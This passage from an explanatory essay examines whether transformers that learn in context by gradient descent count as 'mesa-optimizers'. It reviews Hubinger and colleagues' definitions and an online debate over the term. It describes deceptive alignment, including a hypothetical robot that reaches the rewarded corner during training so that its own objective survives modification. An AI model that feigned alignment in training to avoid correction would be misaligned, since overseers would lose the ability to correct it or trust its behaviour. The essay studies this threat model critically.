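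The test was not very demanding, however, because most steering strengths were only 0.1 apart. A left-out value usually had close neighbors in the fitted data, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted it well. Fitting the formula to short prompts and using it to predict results for long ones would be a harder test. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, which can look more orderly than the model's response to any one of them. With very strong steering, the formula no longer fit and the model's answers approached chance.

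The power $1-\alpha$ also differs from what Bayes' rule gives in the simplest case, where the examples are independent and the two alternatives are fixed. Each example then adds the same amount to the log odds, so the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. Under the power law with $\alpha=0.5$, 100 examples count for only ten times as much as one. Bayes' rule could also give diminishing returns, for instance if "not this persona" covered many other personas and the examples gradually ruled out the least similar. But the researchers took the power law from earlier observations of language models instead of deriving it from such a prior.

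The formula is a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, so it would hold for any mechanism in which their effects add before the model turns its scores into probabilities. For instance, if the examples produced a function vector that grew longer as they accumulated, and steering added a second vector in the same direction, the same equation would follow without any inference over personas. The fit also cannot show that steering changes the prior rather than the evidence, because the formula adds the prior and evidence terms together.

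The steering experiments go beyond observing outputs because they change the model's activations. Shifting activations along one direction in one layer changes the log odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. Showing that this direction represents a belief updated by the examples would also require evidence that the examples themselves move the activations along it by the amount the formula requires. The closest experiment offers little support for this. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples and scaled them to equal length. These vectors had a weaker effect than one computed without examples, and adding the first example sharply changed their direction. The researchers leave open how a language model would carry out the inference and whether the process resembles any known algorithm.

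## Whether a model that takes gradient steps is an optimizer

If a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, then one optimization process, training, has produced another. Von Oswald and colleagues drew this conclusion, writing that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The term comes from AI safety research, where it is part of an argument about systems that pursue goals their designers did not choose.

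### The definition and the worry behind it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The process that trains a neural network is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on the training loss. They call this process the base optimizer and its loss the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

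Behavior alone does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it was the designer who searched for a way to do that. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and said that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

The safety concern is that programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead. In a building with blue doors, it would then navigate competently to the wrong objects. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two objectives agree. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a system with the wrong objective behaves well during training to keep that objective from being changed.

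"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave theoretical reasons to expect mesa-optimizers, mostly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one. Alignment researchers were therefore interested in a small transformer whose weights match a gradient step, as a possible example they could examine in detail.

### The dispute over the fixed loss

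The debate took place in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary posted on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The summary's writer thought that earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning had also shown mesa-optimization, and found it more interesting that some mesa-optimization seems to work by something like gradient descent.

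Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that calling such a layer an optimizer "strikes me as vacuous". A program that can work out the gradient of any loss function is different from one that computes a single formula that happens to be the gradient of one particular loss. The attention layer is of the second kind, so one can't separate its gradient descent from the squared error and apply it to another loss. nostalgebraist argued that if an optimizer doesn't have to be able to change its objective, every program is an optimizer, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program behaves as it does. And if real language models have to work out the objective from the prompt, a layer with a fixed objective can't explain how they learn.

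Hubinger and colleagues also note that an objective can be invented to fit a system's behavior. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Their definition therefore requires the system to use its objective in a search. Squared error, however, is not invented in this way, because one can state it without knowing what the layer does.

The worked example shows that the layer's update rule is fixed. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the query 3 and a step of 1/6 from zero, the layer predicts 4. A gradient step on the *absolute* errors would use only the sign of each error, so the weight would be $\frac16(1+2)=0.5$ and the prediction 1.5. If the second output were 30 instead of 3, the layer would predict 31, but the prediction after a step on absolute errors would still be 1.5. No instruction in the prompt could make the layer discount the outlier,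 because its prediction is always linear in the outputs.

Rebuilding the layer for absolute error would take only one change, though. The values in the construction contain the errors, and replacing each error with its sign changes the loss but nothing else in the layer. Because the loss is set in one identifiable part of the construction, "a single unit" is somewhat too strong. But a person would have to make the change, and nostalgebraist had already allowed that someone could probably build a layer with a different formula fixed in it.

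A commenter in the thread asked whether a circuit would count as an optimizer if it could switch between squared error, absolute error and largest error depending on the prompt. The commenter also asked whether it would count if the switch were a parameter inside the network, and how much of a circuit one can change before it becomes a new circuit. They suspected that there is no clear cutoff. The transformer that Bai and colleagues constructed comes close to the first case, because it applies linear or logistic regression depending on the examples. But it chooses from a short list of built-in losses and couldn't take on a new one.

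The same thread contains a defense of davidad's use of the word, based on the 2019 definition, on the grounds that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and squared error is an objective. The definition does support davidad on one point, since it does not require the objective to be swappable, and a program that can only play chess still searches. But the definition does require an explicit representation of the objective, and nostalgebraist denied that the layer has one.

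### Four criteria applied to three kinds of model

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "optimizer" as one property. The table separates four properties, with the deep model assumed to take one gradient step per layer.

| Criterion | One linear attention layer | Deep regression model | Text-pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objective that can be varied | No, only the data change | Only among built-in losses, in some constructions | In behavior, but with no known inner loss |
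| A set of candidates | One new weight vector | One new weight vector per layer | Unknown within a forward pass |
| Repeated improvement | No | Yes | Unknown |
| A goal beyond the prediction | No | No | Not tested by the regression experiments |

The single layer meets the first criterion less well than its description suggests. Starting from a weight of zero, it predicts zero for every example, so each error is just the output given in the prompt, apart from its sign, and the layer never has to compare a prediction with a target. In a stack of constructed layers, the second layer works with the remaining errors, which depend on the first layer's update. The stack is a better case for an explicit objective, although the evidence that trained deep models follow such a scheme is mostly about their outputs.

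An objective acquired in training can also be the wrong one for a new prompt. In their later paper, von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the mechanism is "acquired through training". Their transformers, trained on dynamical systems, appeared to form false pairs when given regression examples. The failure resembles that of the agent that seeks red things, except that the only harm is a worse prediction. Tuning extra tokens in the prompt improved the predictions without changing the model's weights, so the input can redirect the process to some extent. But finding those tokens took further optimization, and better predictions do not show that the model switched to a different loss.

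A language model's behavior can vary with the objective stated in a request, such as finding the shortest route or the cheapest one. To meet the definition, the model would also have to represent that objective and use it to guide a search. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks how GPT would determine the loss from a prompt in natural language. The regression experiments can't show how, because their training fixes the loss in advance.

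A system can meet the second criterion without listing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as a search through possible weights, although gradient descent holds only one set of weights at a time. By that standard, a deep regression model could qualify. Calling a single layer's computation a search stretches the meaning of the word, because the layer moves only once, by a fixed formula, to a weight vector that it never stores.

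Oddly, this criterion counts a network as an optimizer if it takes a few gradient steps and stops short of the minimum, but not if it computes least squares with a closed formula, as a few of Hagiwara's networks seem to. Such a network reaches the lowest possible loss, but it does so without trying any other weights. A network that averages the predictions of many hypotheses is not an optimizer either, because it selects none of them. Whether a transformer is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on which algorithm it runs, and the experiments on deeper models leave that open.

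Language models can also search by writing out candidates. A model that drafts three plans and picks the cheapest compares candidates against an objective from the prompt. But this search takes many forward passes, and the model could do it regardless of how it learns from examples.

Repeated improvement is easy to see in the construction. In the worked example, the sum of squared errors falls from 13 to 0.56 after one layer and to 0.21 after two, close to its minimum of 0.2. The trained single layer improved repeatedly only when the experimenters reapplied it. To test a language model for repeated improvement, one would first have to know which loss to measure.

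### A loss on the prompt and a goal in the world

The inner loss of a regression model depends only on the numbers in the prompt, not on what happens after the prediction. The candidate solutions are weight vectors, not actions that could change the data, the user or the model's training.

Several commenters thought this mattered more than the definition. One argued that the danger lies in objectives that score outcomes in the real world, and that a system minimizing something like $(x^2-2)^2$ is harmless. Another objected to reserving the word "optimizer" for systems that seek power, since the training process would then not be one. In a further reply, a commenter accepted that these transformers optimize only the fit to their context, but saw a consequence for deceptive alignment. Some people had doubted that training would ever favor a network with an optimization algorithm inside it.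 The result answers that doubt, but leaves open the separate question of whether training would favor a learned optimizer with goals about the world.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what deceptive alignment would take with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two are training episodes. If the robot goes to B in the first, training changes its objective and it reaches B once in all. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives and it can reach B in the remaining three. The strategy depends on three conditions:

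1. The robot's objective extends across changes to its weights.
2. It has a model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

A regression transformer fails the first condition because its loss is formed from one prompt and has no term for later prompts or the model's own future weights. The experiments also give no evidence that it meets the other two.

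Training can find gradient steps, but this is weak evidence that it would readily find other inner optimizers, such as a search over plans. A linear attention layer is already close to a gradient step, and each further layer can lower the error a little more, so training can build the procedure in useful pieces. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a training process which improves a network by small changes may miss an algorithm that helps only once much of it is in place. A search over plans could be one, because it has to predict consequences, score them and compare the scores, and it is not obvious that any of these abilities lowers the loss by itself.

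The results fit another of their arguments better. They suggest that varied tasks favor networks that do more of the work when they run. Let $P$ be the total optimization effort available in training, $N$ the number of tasks that each need a different solution, $x$ the effort the network makes on each task as it runs, and $f(x)$ the cost to training of producing a network that can do this. The effort applied to each task is then

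$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

If $P=100$ and, for illustration, $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is 1 for two tasks and 5 for ten. This agrees with the finding that the trained linear layer resembled gradient descent only when its training tasks were varied enough. But the argument covers any calculation that adapts to the task, so it applies to a closed formula for least squares as much as to a search.

Hubinger and colleagues also say that their real concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that. An agent could head for red objects by fixed habit, without any search, and still end up in the wrong place. To find out whether a language model has goals about the world, researchers would have to look for the outcomes it predicts and how it ranks them, then change the ranking and see whether its behavior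 changes. Evidence about whether it learns from examples by gradient descent would neither establish such goals nor rule them out.
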